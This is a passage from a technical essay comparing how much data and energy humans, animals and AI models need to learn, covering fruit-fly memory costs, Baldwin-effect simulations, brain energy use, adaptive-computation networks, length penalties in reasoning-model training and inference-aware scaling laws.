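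The essay also counts what children take in through their senses. Each eye sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. Allowing for the overlap between the eyes, that comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. This is about 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in a leading collection of 40 trillion tokens, if each token carries about four bits.

Gwern, Patel and Byrnes all doubt that this explains much. Gwern argues that raw bits are a poor measure, since someone sitting in a room looking at a screen sees nearly the same picture every second. Byrnes, who guesses that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, points out that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. These are strong objections to the claim that people are clever because they take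 in so much data. They don't show that the gap in data is as large as it first seemed, because a blind child still hears, touches and acts, and can ask questions about whatever is unclear.

Byrnes agrees that 30 hours of driving lessons are not comparable to a self-driving system's whole training, but he denies having argued otherwise. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, since that would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have done. The essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing algorithm had a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. The author thinks such a network would be too big for a car's computer. Nobody has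 built one, so both views are guesses.

The algorithm EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. On a standard set of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 after about two hours of play on each. It did very badly on some others, scoring about 100 on *Private Eye*, where people score about 70,000. A planner like this gets more from each real experience because it also works through imagined ones, which takes more compute.

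Byrnes doubts that such imagined practice should be left out of the count. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, played 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, he would still regard the 40 million as important. People also rehearse in their heads, but they mostly stop attending to their senses while they do so. In his view, their rehearsal therefore replaces some of their data instead of adding to it.

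### Games without prior knowledge

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game to remove familiar cues, but kept the rules and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

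| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading pictures (ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background texture hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
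| All of these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage them to continue. The 20-minute figure is the average time to finish, so it probably understates how hard this version was for people in general.

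Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program that earned extra reward for exploring. It could not manage the full game, so they gave it a smaller one. Plain blocks, decoys and hidden platforms made no significant difference to it, because it had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. They think this is because the program's design assumes that visual patterns mean the same thing wherever they appear, which is a piece of prior knowledge its engineers built in.

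Such results support a weaker conclusion than the one drawn by a commenter on the LessWrong essay, who took them to imply that people's learning algorithm is nothing special once their prior knowledge is gone. In an earlier test on a small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, a ratio of more than 1,300. Removing the visual cues from the larger game slowed people down about elevenfold, to 20 minutes. At the same rate of pressing, that is about 60,000 presses, still far fewer than the program needed for an easier game. People still knew some useful things, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the character left, so the experiment can't separate better learning from the knowledge that Dubey and colleagues left in place.

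Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach by giving a program knowledge like a person's. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains several kinds of objects, that things happen when objects touch, and that some events win or lose the game. It infers the rules that best explain what it has seen, seeks out collisions it hasn't yet observed, and uses the rules to plan ahead. The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. Every object appeared as a block of plain colour, so neither the people nor EMPA could guess what it was from its appearance.

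The learning score depended on how many levels a player finished and how few steps it took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning program, was more than 100 times worse than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times worse on 22. In a game modelled on *Zelda*, people and EMPA finished within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth.

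This shows that the right assumptions can cut the data needed by a factor of a thousand or more, but EMPA had an unusually good set. Its assumptions came from the language the games were written in, and it received a list of objects and their positions, while DDQN had to learn from scratch. EMPA also needed its methods of exploring and planning, and it failed to win many of the games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced them with simpler ones. They describe people's assumptions as a product of "evolution, development and culture" and leave open how much each contributes.

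### What the gap reveals about levels

For the mixed reading, the important question is where this prior knowledge comes from. A child's expectation that keys open doors comes from experience, while the tendency to see the world as separate objects appears by about two months of age. Dubey and colleagues note that the knowledge infants acquire earliest also mattered most in the games they tested. Early appearance makes it more likely that genes are responsible, but a two-month-old has already spent weeks looking at things. The experiments show that prior knowledge accounts for part of the data gap, but they can't show whether it came from evolution or childhood.

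Token counts don't show that pretraining lies halfway between evolution and lifetime learning either. Pretraining uses far more data than a person receives and far less than evolution had, if one counts the experience of Zador's quadrillions of animals. But selection used only each animal's number of offspring, so evolution's data could be vast or tiny depending on what one counts. People could also need less data than models for reasons unrelated to inheritance, such as a better learning algorithm or a larger network.

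A more direct test is to first train a model on what evolution supposedly provides, then measure how much text it still needs. According to the LessWrong essay, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this. Before ordinary training, they trained a network on about 160 million tokens of artificial patterns that contained no words or facts. Each pattern was generated by a different random rule, which the network had to infer from context. The network then learned real text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from random weights, and it did better than one first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

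This resembles Karpathy's division, since the patterns could teach the network how to find a rule but nothing about the world. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers. But a 1.6-fold speed-up reduces the text needed by less than 40%, and the gap in data between people and models is at least 50,000-fold. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of preparation, and others might do much more. So far, though, the part of evolution's work that researchers have done separately accounts for very little of that gap.

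## Three biological costs: searching, learning and running

Counts of words and tokens leave out most of what goes into animals' abilities. Testing designs through natural selection takes whole lives. Each animal also uses energy and time to learn, and makes mistakes that can injure or kill it. Its brain needs energy from food every day, even when it learns nothing.

| Cost | What it consists of | Who bears it | Does selection favour reducing it? |
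|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Generations, lives and deaths | Every animal in the lineage | Only as a side effect of selection for something else |
| Learning | Energy, time and dangerous mistakes | The animal that learns, and often its parents | Yes, if cheaper learners leave more offspring |
| Running | Food for the brain the animal already has | The same animal, all its life | Yes, if cheaper brains leave more offspring |

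An animal that wastes energy on learning or on running its brain has less left for survival and reproduction. Waste in the evolutionary search does not penalize any individual in this way.

### Evolution's search cost

Each animal is one test of its genome, so the cost of evolution's search is the sum of all the lives in the lineage, including the resources those animals used for learning and for running their brains.

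A human body running at 100 watts for 20 years uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. Hledík and colleagues estimate that selection can add at most 0.06 bits to the human genome per birth. By this rough calculation, each added bit takes about 290,000 kilowatt-hours. The true figure is probably much higher, because selection rarely reaches that limit and births usually outnumber the effective population assumed in the estimate.

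Finding a good design in fewer generations does not help any individual animal leave more offspring. Selection acts on differences between animals alive at about the same time, so a mouse whose distant descendants will adapt quickly has no advantage over its neighbours today. The search also uses no separate resources, because the animals would have eaten, fought and died anyway, and the improvement in their genes is a by-product.

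The main traits that change the speed of evolution's search are the mutation rate and the generation time. A higher mutation rate produces more variants for selection to act on, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A gene that makes DNA copying less accurate therefore usually harms its carrier's descendants. In bacteria, which pass on their genomes nearly whole, such a gene can still spread because it is inherited along with any useful mutation it causes. Sexual reproduction separates the two. If they are on different chromosomes, only about half of the offspring that inherit the useful mutation also inherit the gene that caused it, and after five generations only about one in 32 of the mutation's carriers still has that gene. In sexual species, selection therefore mostly favors a lower mutation rate, which reduces harmful mutations, even when a faster search would help the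 species.

Selection can shorten or lengthen generations. Suppose some animals have two surviving young at age one and then die, while others have three at age two and then die. If nothing limits their numbers, after ten years an early-breeding founder has 1,024 living descendants and a late-breeding founder has 243. Selection favours early breeding here, which also gives the population twice as many generations per century. Selection favours later breeding if waiting produces enough extra young. Humans breed late, perhaps partly because children need many years to learn.

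### What learning costs a fruit fly

*No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) lists the costs of learning. A brain that can learn takes extra energy to build and use. A learner performs badly until it has learned, which wastes part of its life. It also makes mistakes, some minor, such as eating a bad-tasting berry, and some serious, such as falling off a precipice.

Experiments on fruit flies give the best measurements of these costs, and they separate the cost of having the ability to learn from the cost of using it. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Mery and Kawecki kept populations for 51 generations in conditions they expected to favour flies that learn associations, and the flies' learning improved. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), they found that better learning consistently evolved together with weaker competitive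 ability in the larvae. The larvae did worse whether or not they had to learn anything, so this is a cost of having the ability.

*Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies from lines selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Lines selected for learning had shorter lives. Flies that evolved on poor food also became worse learners, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008).

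Faster learning does not always come with such large trade-offs. *What are the costs of learning?* describes selection for fast learning in *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in other insects. Fast learners evolved within 10 generations, and their brains were no larger than those of the control wasps. Measurements of lifespan, fat reserves, body size and egg numbers in wasps with no learning experience showed only modest trade-offs. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* reports links between learning and poorer foraging in bumblebees, slower development in mites, and fewer offspring in guppies and butterflies.

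In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* (2005), Mery and Kawecki tested whether using the ability to learn harms flies. They trained flies to associate a smell with a mild electric shock. Flies that rest between training sessions form long-term memory, which requires their cells to make new proteins. Flies trained without breaks form anaesthesia-resistant memory, which requires no new protein but typically fades within four days. After training, they deprived the flies of food and water. Long-term memory made the flies more susceptible to this stress, while anaesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect.

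Flies that had just formed long-term memories died on average four hours (19%) earlier than the control flies, according to Fagan (2005), who covered the experiment for Alzforum, a website about Alzheimer's research. This implies that the controls lasted about 21 hours. Both kinds of training paired smells with shocks, so the shocks don't explain the difference. Fagan attributes the earlier deaths to making protein.

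Well-fed flies can avoid these deaths by eating more. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, cite an experiment in which flies doubled their sugar consumption while they formed long-term memories of a bad experience. Starving flies can't eat more, and Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat found in 2013 that such flies stop forming these memories.

Plaçais and Preat then tested whether the shutdown protects the flies. According to National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die*, they put temperature-sensitive proteins into the neurons of the memory pathway that made them fire above 28°C. Starved flies could form lasting memories again, but their lives were about a third shorter. The extra firing did not shorten the lives of flies that received only the smells, only the shocks or neither. This is stronger evidence than the 2005 experiment because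 it rules out the shocks, the smells and the artificial firing as causes on their own.

Hungry flies still learn some things. They have to be hungry to learn that a smell goes with sugar, and a single session gives them a long-term memory of it. A starving fly may benefit at once from knowing where the sugar is, but knowing about a danger helps only if the fly lives long enough to meet it again. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* treats the choice of whether to learn as an investment, in which the animal uses energy now for a lesson that may or may not help it later.

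In April 2026, ESPCI Paris' *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* described work by Francés and colleagues in which learning about a danger briefly changed how flies perceived their internal energy state. The researchers compare the change to a decoy because the hunger does not track the body's needs. They suggest that circuits that monitor energy may help determine what a brain stores, but say their results do not directly apply to humans.

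### The energy of changing synapses

If learning one lesson can shorten a fly's remaining life by a fifth, an animal that learns thousands of things needs an efficient way to store them. Li and van Rossum calculated how much energy a brain would waste if it followed standard learning rules literally.

In one model, the energy needed to change a synapse is proportional to the size of the change. If a synapse receives updates of +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and +1, it ends up only 2 units stronger but has used energy for 6 units of change. The waste grows with longer training because the updates from different lessons keep undoing each other. After 100 steps of one unit in random directions, a synapse is typically only about 8 units from where it started.

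Li and van Rossum worked this out for a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that learns to sort patterns into two groups. A perceptron with N synapses can sort at most about 2N random patterns. If it learns P patterns, it spends more energy than a direct move to the final weights would need, by a factor of

√(πP) / (2 − P/N)

With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, the factor is 56. With 1,900 patterns, close to the maximum, the formula gives about 770. Simulations gave about 900, because the weights end up slightly closer to their starting values than the formula assumes, which makes the direct route shorter. The large factor near the maximum matters for biology because there is evidence that neurons in the cerebellum and cortex operate near their maximum capacity.

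In their solution, synaptic caching, each synapse has a temporary part and a permanent part. Updates go into the temporary part, which takes little energy but fades. When the temporary change at any synapse of a neuron passes a threshold, the neuron makes the changes at all its synapses permanent and starts again. In the example with six updates, the synapse would make one permanent change of 2 units. If the temporary part uses no energy and never fades, waiting until the end is always best. Otherwise there is an ideal threshold, because one that is too low wastes energy on permanent changes and one that is too high lets memories fade before the neuron stores them.

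In a network of spiking neurons, whose signals are brief pulses like those in a brain, caching saved 80% of the energy in the best case, where temporary changes use no energy and don't fade. Without caching, a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits used at least 20 times the minimum energy. With caching, it used anywhere from the minimum to as much as without caching, depending on how quickly the temporary changes faded and how much energy they used. Networks of intermediate size used the least energy, because one that was barely big enough needed long training and a very large one had more synapses to change.

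Nobody has measured how much energy a real synapse uses when it changes, so how much caching saves in an actual brain is unknown. The basic result doesn't depend much on the details, however, and it held when Li and van Rossum assumed that only strengthening a synapse uses energy. A later paper, *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, notes that caching resembles batching in machine learning.

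The two kinds of fly memory seem to match the model's low-energy and high-energy changes. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* describes mutant flies that can't form long-term memories and that remember less the more spaced training they receive. The review's interpretation is that flies delete the low-energy memory when they would normally form the high-energy one. Synaptic caching also clears the temporary part when it writes the permanent one, so a fly that could clear but not write would also remember less after more spaced training.

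### How learned settings become inherited

Learning can reduce the search evolution has to do by shifting some of it to the learner. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrates this with a deliberately extreme simulation. An organism's brain has 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. Form 1 of the gene sets the connection correctly, form 0 sets it wrongly, and form ? installs a switch that the organism has to set by learning. A brain gives an advantage only if all 20 connections are correct.

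There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to set 20 connections, and getting 19 right gives no more advantage than getting none right. Selection on inherited settings alone therefore has no partial improvements to favor, and it never solved the problem. Even if it had found the answer by luck, mating would probably have broken up the combination. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that an organism with the right genes would have, on average, less than one child that also had them.

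In the version with learning, each organism gets 1,000 trials, and in each trial it sets all its switches at random. If it hits the right combination, it keeps those settings. Mayley gives the formula for its fitness:

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

Here i is the trial on which the organism succeeded. Success on trial 100 gives a fitness of 18.1, and success on trial 900 gives only 2.9. An organism that never succeeds gets 1, and one born with all 20 settings right gets 20. Fitter organisms tend to have more offspring. The formula leaves out energy use and risk of injury, so the only cost of learning is wasted time.

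The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of the genes are ?s, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s, so only about three organisms have no 0s and can succeed. Once some succeed, their descendants take over and 0s become rare. Selection then acts against the ?s. An organism with q ?s has a 1 in 2^q chance of success on each trial, and its expected fitness is the average of the fitness formula over all possible outcomes.

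| Number of ?s, with all other genes correct | Average trials needed | Expected fitness | Extra offspring if one ? were a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 | 0.2% |

Organisms that inherit a 1 where others have a ? find the right combination sooner and have more offspring. Over generations, inherited settings replace learned ones, even though no organism passes on what it learned. Biologists call this genetic assimilation.

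The process stalls before it finishes. An organism with one ? needs only two trials on average, so it gains almost nothing by inheriting the last setting. When half of the population has a 1 at some position and half has a ?, a 0.2% advantage raises the share of 1s by about 0.05 percentage points per generation. Chance typically moves that share by about 1.6 points in either direction. The simulation has no mutation, so if the 1s disappear by chance, they can't return. Mayley credits this explanation to a 1993 paper by Inman Harvey, who called the stall the puzzle of the persistent question marks.

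Hinton and Nowlan conclude that in a hard search, one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism, and it takes far less time and energy. Their 1,000 organisms can together make up to a million learning trials per generation. But each organism learns only for its own benefit, so the shorter evolutionary search is again a by-product.

The simulation's relevance to real animals is uncertain. Hinton and Nowlan say that the effect matters only where selection would otherwise have no slope to follow, and that nobody knows how common such problems are in nature. The organism also has to recognise success, an ability that must have evolved earlier. Downing (2009), in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, calls the theory very plausible but unproven in biology. He also finds genetic assimilation hard to reconcile with organisms controlled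 by neural networks.

Mayley's simulations vary the cost of learning. Each organism has 20 genes, each 0 or 1, and its fitness is the number of 1s in its body. In the simplest version, the body starts as a copy of the genes, and learning can correct one of its settings. Mayley ran populations of 100 organisms for 100 generations and repeated each experiment 20 times.

When learning carried no penalty, an organism with 19 correct genes scored as well as one with 20, because it could learn the last setting. By the end, only about 15% of the population had all 20 in their genes. When every organism that used learning lost half a point, the share rose to about 90%, and new mutations accounted for the other 10%. In both cases, the population reached the best score sooner with learning than without it, though the gain was smaller with the penalty. According to the editorial *Evolution, Learning,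 and Instinct*, the journal version of the work made the penalty proportional to the distance between what an organism was born with and what it learned.

Making learning costly doesn't lead evolution to replace it with inherited traits if the genes can't easily encode what the animal learns. In another version of the simulation, Mayley scrambled the relationship between genes and bodies so that inheriting one learned correction required changing 19 of the 20 genes. Every organism kept learning and incurring the cost of learning, and the population never reached the best score.

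Mayley distinguishes between scoring an organism throughout its life, as nature does, and scoring it only after it has finished learning, which removes the penalty for performing poorly while it learns. Midler and Pan Vazquez scored their networks only after training, so a network that began with no skill was not penalized as long as it caught up by then. This may explain why skill at birth never improved in their experiment.

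### The cost of running a brain

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, according to figures Li and van Rossum cite. Per kilogram, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. If a resting person uses 100 watts, the brain uses about 20, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour a day.

Signalling uses most of that energy. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used anatomical and physiological measurements to estimate how much energy each part of signalling uses in rodent grey matter. Action potentials, the electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres, used nearly half, and their effects on the receiving side of synapses used about a third. Maintaining the voltage that neurons need before they can fire used about an eighth. Later measurements showed that mammals' action potentials waste less energy than Attwell and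 Laughlin had assumed, so their real share is probably smaller.

Running a brain takes energy every day, so there is steady selection for brains that use less. Li and van Rossum list features of the brain that researchers explain as ways to save energy. One is sparse coding, in which only a small fraction of neurons are active at a time. Another is the unreliability of synapses, which often fail to pass on a signal and so save the energy needed to transmit it. Animals can also reduce their brain's energy use temporarily. Quanta Magazine's *The brain has a low power mode that blunts our senses* (2022) reports that brains short of food may save energy by cutting back on the processes that use the most, which dulls the senses.

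The energy used for learning and the energy used for running are hard to separate because a brain does both at once in the same tissue. An action potential that carries a signal across a synapse can also help strengthen that synapse. The 20% figure therefore covers both, whereas a data centre can measure training and use separately. The two amounts also affect each other. For example, a brain can use energy to learn which connections to remove, then use less afterwards because it has fewer to run.

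The fly experiments avoid this problem by comparing flies that received the same smells and shocks but stored them differently. They measure the extra energy needed to make a memory last. They don't include the energy used to perceive the smells and shocks, which learning also requires.

The estimated energy a human child uses for learning depends heavily on what is counted. A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Most of this is energy for learning if we count all the brain activity that the child's experience required. If we count only the extra energy used to change synapses, the figure could be far smaller, but nobody knows by how much. Selection acts on how much food the whole animal needs and how many offspring it leaves, not on learning and running separately, so an efficient brain could result from pressure on either or both.

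## Who pays for compute when a model is trained and used

An animal gets the energy for learning and for running its brain from the same food, so wasting energy on either leaves it with less. A developer likewise pays for the compute to train and run a language model, but gradient descent optimizes only the objective the developer wrote, not the compute bill. An operation can therefore cost money without affecting the weights that training produces, depending on the stage.

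### A pass through the network costs the same whatever the weights

Pretraining minimizes the error in predicting the next token. Developers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Weight decay does not penalize compute, because a chip takes as long to multiply by a small number as by a large one.

Adding such a penalty to the loss would change nothing, because the amount of arithmetic hardly depends on the values of the weights. By the usual approximation, a network with N weights needs 2N operations to process a token and 6N to train on one. Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, therefore uses about 64 billion operations to process each token, however hard the next word is to predict. Its main pretraining run took about 10²⁴ operations. Adding that total to the loss would have added a constant, which has zero gradient.

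In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes explains why the arithmetic is so uniform. He imagines two computers running models with the same architecture, one trained to predict English words and the other to predict image pixels. At any moment, both computers use the same number of processor cores, copy the same amount of data between the same kinds of memory and multiply the contents of the same two registers. Apart from small exceptions, such as an instruction that sets negative values to zero, only the numbers in the registers differ. In contrast, a computer sorting a list and a computer analysing the frequencies in a sound would be doing quite different things. Programmers wrote a separate program for each task, and a compiler, the software that translates code into machine steps, found suitable steps for each. For a neural network, the compiler translates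 one program before anyone knows the weights, so its steps have to work for all possible weights.

Byrnes argues that this comes from how people build the programs, not from the algorithms themselves. A programmer could make the sorting and sound programs run through identical steps by having both computers simulate the same very simple machine, but both programs would then run many orders of magnitude slower. He also imagines a "superintelligent compiler" that finds a part of a trained network that clumsily imitates computer memory and rewrites it to use the chip's real memory. The result might run a billion times faster, but he doesn't expect such a compiler to exist before AGI.

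Suppose a network with 64 layers could do a sum by a method that takes five layers or one that takes forty. If both methods always give the same answers, they have the same loss. They also cost the developer the same amount to run, since all 64 layers run either way. Pretraining therefore does not favour the five-layer method for using fewer layers.

Training may still favour a method that leaves 59 layers free for the calculations that follow the sum. Depth and width limit how much a network can compute, but they don't penalise each operation it uses within that limit. The limit matters only when some useful calculation doesn't fit within it. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to get as much performance as possible from a network of limited size, and they describe the need to finish before the output as an implicit penalty on slow algorithms. But when training finds a method that needs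 fewer layers, other useful calculations fill the freed layers, and the network uses as many operations as before.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights. This reduces the compute used per token, but developers usually fix the number of blocks per token in advance, so that amount still doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

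### Networks that can stop early

A penalty on compute can shape the weights only if the weights affect how much compute the network uses. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network where they do. It takes inputs one at a time and can repeat its calculation on each input up to 100 times. After each repetition, an extra output called the halting unit gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops repeating when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is an average of all the intermediate results, weighted by the halting numbers, except that the last result gets whatever weight is left over.

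For example, if the halting numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three steps and gives the results weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The training objective is

loss = prediction error + τ × (number of steps + leftover weight)

where τ is the price of a step. In the example, the charge is 3.2τ. The number of steps changes only in jumps, so it has no useful slope, but the leftover weight varies smoothly. If training raises the first halting number to 0.4, the leftover falls to 0.1 and the charge to 3.1τ. At 0.5 the first two numbers add up to 1, and the network stops after two steps.

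Graves says that a network with no penalty for each step of computation tends to continue for as long as it can, because stopping means making a prediction and risking an error. He tested the method on a puzzle in which the network received 64 numbers at once and had to decide whether the count of ones was odd or even. Networks that could not repeat their calculation were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With penalties of 0.03 or less per step, the average error was below 5%, and lower penalties gave faster and more accurate learning. He had to choose the penalty by hand, and the networks' behaviour was quite sensitive to it. He notes that the choice could be better founded if one could express errors and computing time in the same unit, such as money.

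The extra steps did little to improve prediction on text from Wikipedia. The network used more of them at the spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to guess.

In a footnote, Graves reports that when he penalized the expected number of steps, training lowered that number while the network still ran for many steps. Suppose the first halting number is 0.98, just under the threshold, the next eighteen are 0 and the twentieth is close to 1. If these are the probabilities of stopping, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38, but the network runs for all 20. The last result has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but training made its values so large that they dominated anyway. In this example, they would have to be more than 49 times larger than those of the first step.

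*PonderNet* (2021) aimed to fix two weaknesses in Graves's method. The method was sensitive to the size of the penalty on computation, and the penalty's gradient was biased because it reached the weights only through the last step. The idea of varying computation by input has since returned in looped language models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times. A looped model can have the depth of a much larger network without the extra weights, and it could in principle run the block twice for an easy token and eight times for a hard one.

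A looped model does not necessarily vary how much compute it uses. According to *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), the looped model Nanbeige-4.2-3B always runs its block twice. When researchers stopped it after one pass, its output degenerated and its scores fell to zero. The Ouro models have a gate that gives each token a probability of stopping after each pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro's gate learns to tell easy inputs from hard ones through ordinary training, although that training does not explicitly tie stopping to whether another pass would help. Ouro's developers added a specialised exit loss to make that connection.

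Looped models can be more accurate when tokens stop at different depths than when they all stop at the same one. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found this for Ouro and another looped model, Huginn, at every average depth tested on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers trained two of their gates on a model whose other weights they had frozen. A gate trained this way can end the calculation sooner, but the training cannot make the rest of the network more efficient.

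How much compute these gates save is uncertain. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) notes that developers usually report the average number of passes per token. For instance, one model's reported 50% cut in computation was estimated from the passes it skipped, without measuring running time. Chips process many tokens together, so a token that stops early saves time only if the software can put another in its place. Continuous depth batching is designed to do this, but it requires knowing one pass ahead that a token will stop. Accuracy can also fall. One model's predictions worsened by about 0.2 bits per byte of text when it read a single intermediate result instead of the weighted mixture.

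*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) adds that the halting mechanism determines which depths get trained as well as when the network stops. A penalty on extra passes could therefore leave the later passes poorly trained, making them look less useful than they might have been.

### A price on each token

In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the length of the chain depends on the weights. Each extra token requires another pass through the network. For a model of Olmo 3's size, a 4,000-token chain takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, eight times as many as a 500-token chain.

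If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, training is indifferent to this difference. Developers normally set a maximum length, but that is a ceiling again. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a correct answer earns as much after 7,900 tokens as after 500. To create a cost pressure, the developer has to put a price in the reward, for example

reward = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong, minus λ × number of tokens

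Suppose that on some kind of problem, the model can write either a short chain of 500 tokens, which leads to the right answer 70% of the time, or a long one of 4,000 tokens, which does so 90% of the time. The table gives the average reward for each.

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Short chain | Long chain | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Long |
| 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.82 | Long |
| 0.057 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Neither |
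| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Short |

The long chain uses 3,500 more tokens to gain 20 percentage points of accuracy, so training favors the short chain once the penalty exceeds 0.2/3,500 per token, or about 0.057 per thousand tokens. Training would then save 87.5% of the tokens on these problems and lose those 20 points. On easier problems, where the short chain is right 98% of the time and the long one 99%, the threshold is about 0.003 per thousand tokens. A penalty of 0.02 would therefore shorten the chains on easy problems and leave them long on hard ones, as a developer would want.

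Choosing the price λ is the same problem Graves faced. If a right answer is worth a dollar to the user and generating a thousand tokens costs two cents, λ should be 0.02 per thousand tokens. But a right answer about a drug interaction is worth more than one about a crossword clue, and using a single λ assumes they are worth the same.

A penalty on tokens can also teach the model to give up. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the penalty is 0.10 per thousand tokens and every attempt at a hard problem fails. An attempt of 500 tokens scores −0.05 and one of 5,000 tokens scores −0.50, so training favors the quick failure. The developer could apply the penalty only to correct answers, but if a correct answer earns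 1, one that took 12,000 tokens would score −0.20, below the 0 for a wrong answer. The total penalty therefore needs a limit as well.

When every attempt at a problem succeeds, the scores differ only because of length. GRPO in its usual form also divides the scores by their spread within the group. If four correct attempts have different lengths, a length penalty a hundred times smaller therefore gives almost exactly the same scores after this division, and training pushes just as hard towards shorter chains. A developer who sets a very small penalty could see a much stronger effect than expected on problems the model has already mastered.

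The objective penalizes tokens but not the arithmetic inside each pass. Training should therefore favour weights that do more of the computation in each pass, as far as the fixed number of layers allows, and reasoning chains that convey more per token. As with Graves's expected steps, training reduces the quantity in the objective, but here that quantity is close to the compute actually used, because fewer tokens mean fewer passes.

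Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes it as a way of making data. The developer uses compute to generate attempts, finds the good ones with a checker and trains the model to predict them. By the usual counts, generating a token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters, so generation would be only a quarter of the work. But chips are much less efficient at generation, because they produce the tokens of a chain one after another and spend much of the time waiting for memory.

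*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements in which chips reached 40–60% of their top speed in training but sometimes only about 1% when running a model. If chips ran at 50% in training and 1% in generation, generation would take about 94% of their time. A training cluster that generates many attempts at once should do better than 1%, but even at 10%, generation would take more than 60% of the time. A price on tokens can therefore reduce the cost of the training run as well as the cost of later use.

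### The developer's two bills

The developer has a reason to save compute even when the training objective contains no charge for it. Most of the decisions that determine the cost, above all the size of the model, come before training starts. Over a model's whole life, the number of operations is about

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

Training compute and the compute for using the model are both proportional to the number of weights, N, but the amount of training text affects only training compute. For a model that many people will use, choosing fewer weights and making up for the lost quality with more training text can therefore reduce total compute.

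The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues shows by how much, since it gives the loss for any number of weights and training tokens. They looked for the lowest loss at a fixed training compute, while Sardana and colleagues looked for the lowest total compute that reaches a fixed loss. In one of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-weight model and expects users to process two trillion tokens. The table works out that case with their constants, in units of 10²² operations.

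| | 13 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens needed | 0.61 trillion | 1.30 trillion |
| Compute for training | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Compute for use | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 9.9 | 8.3 |

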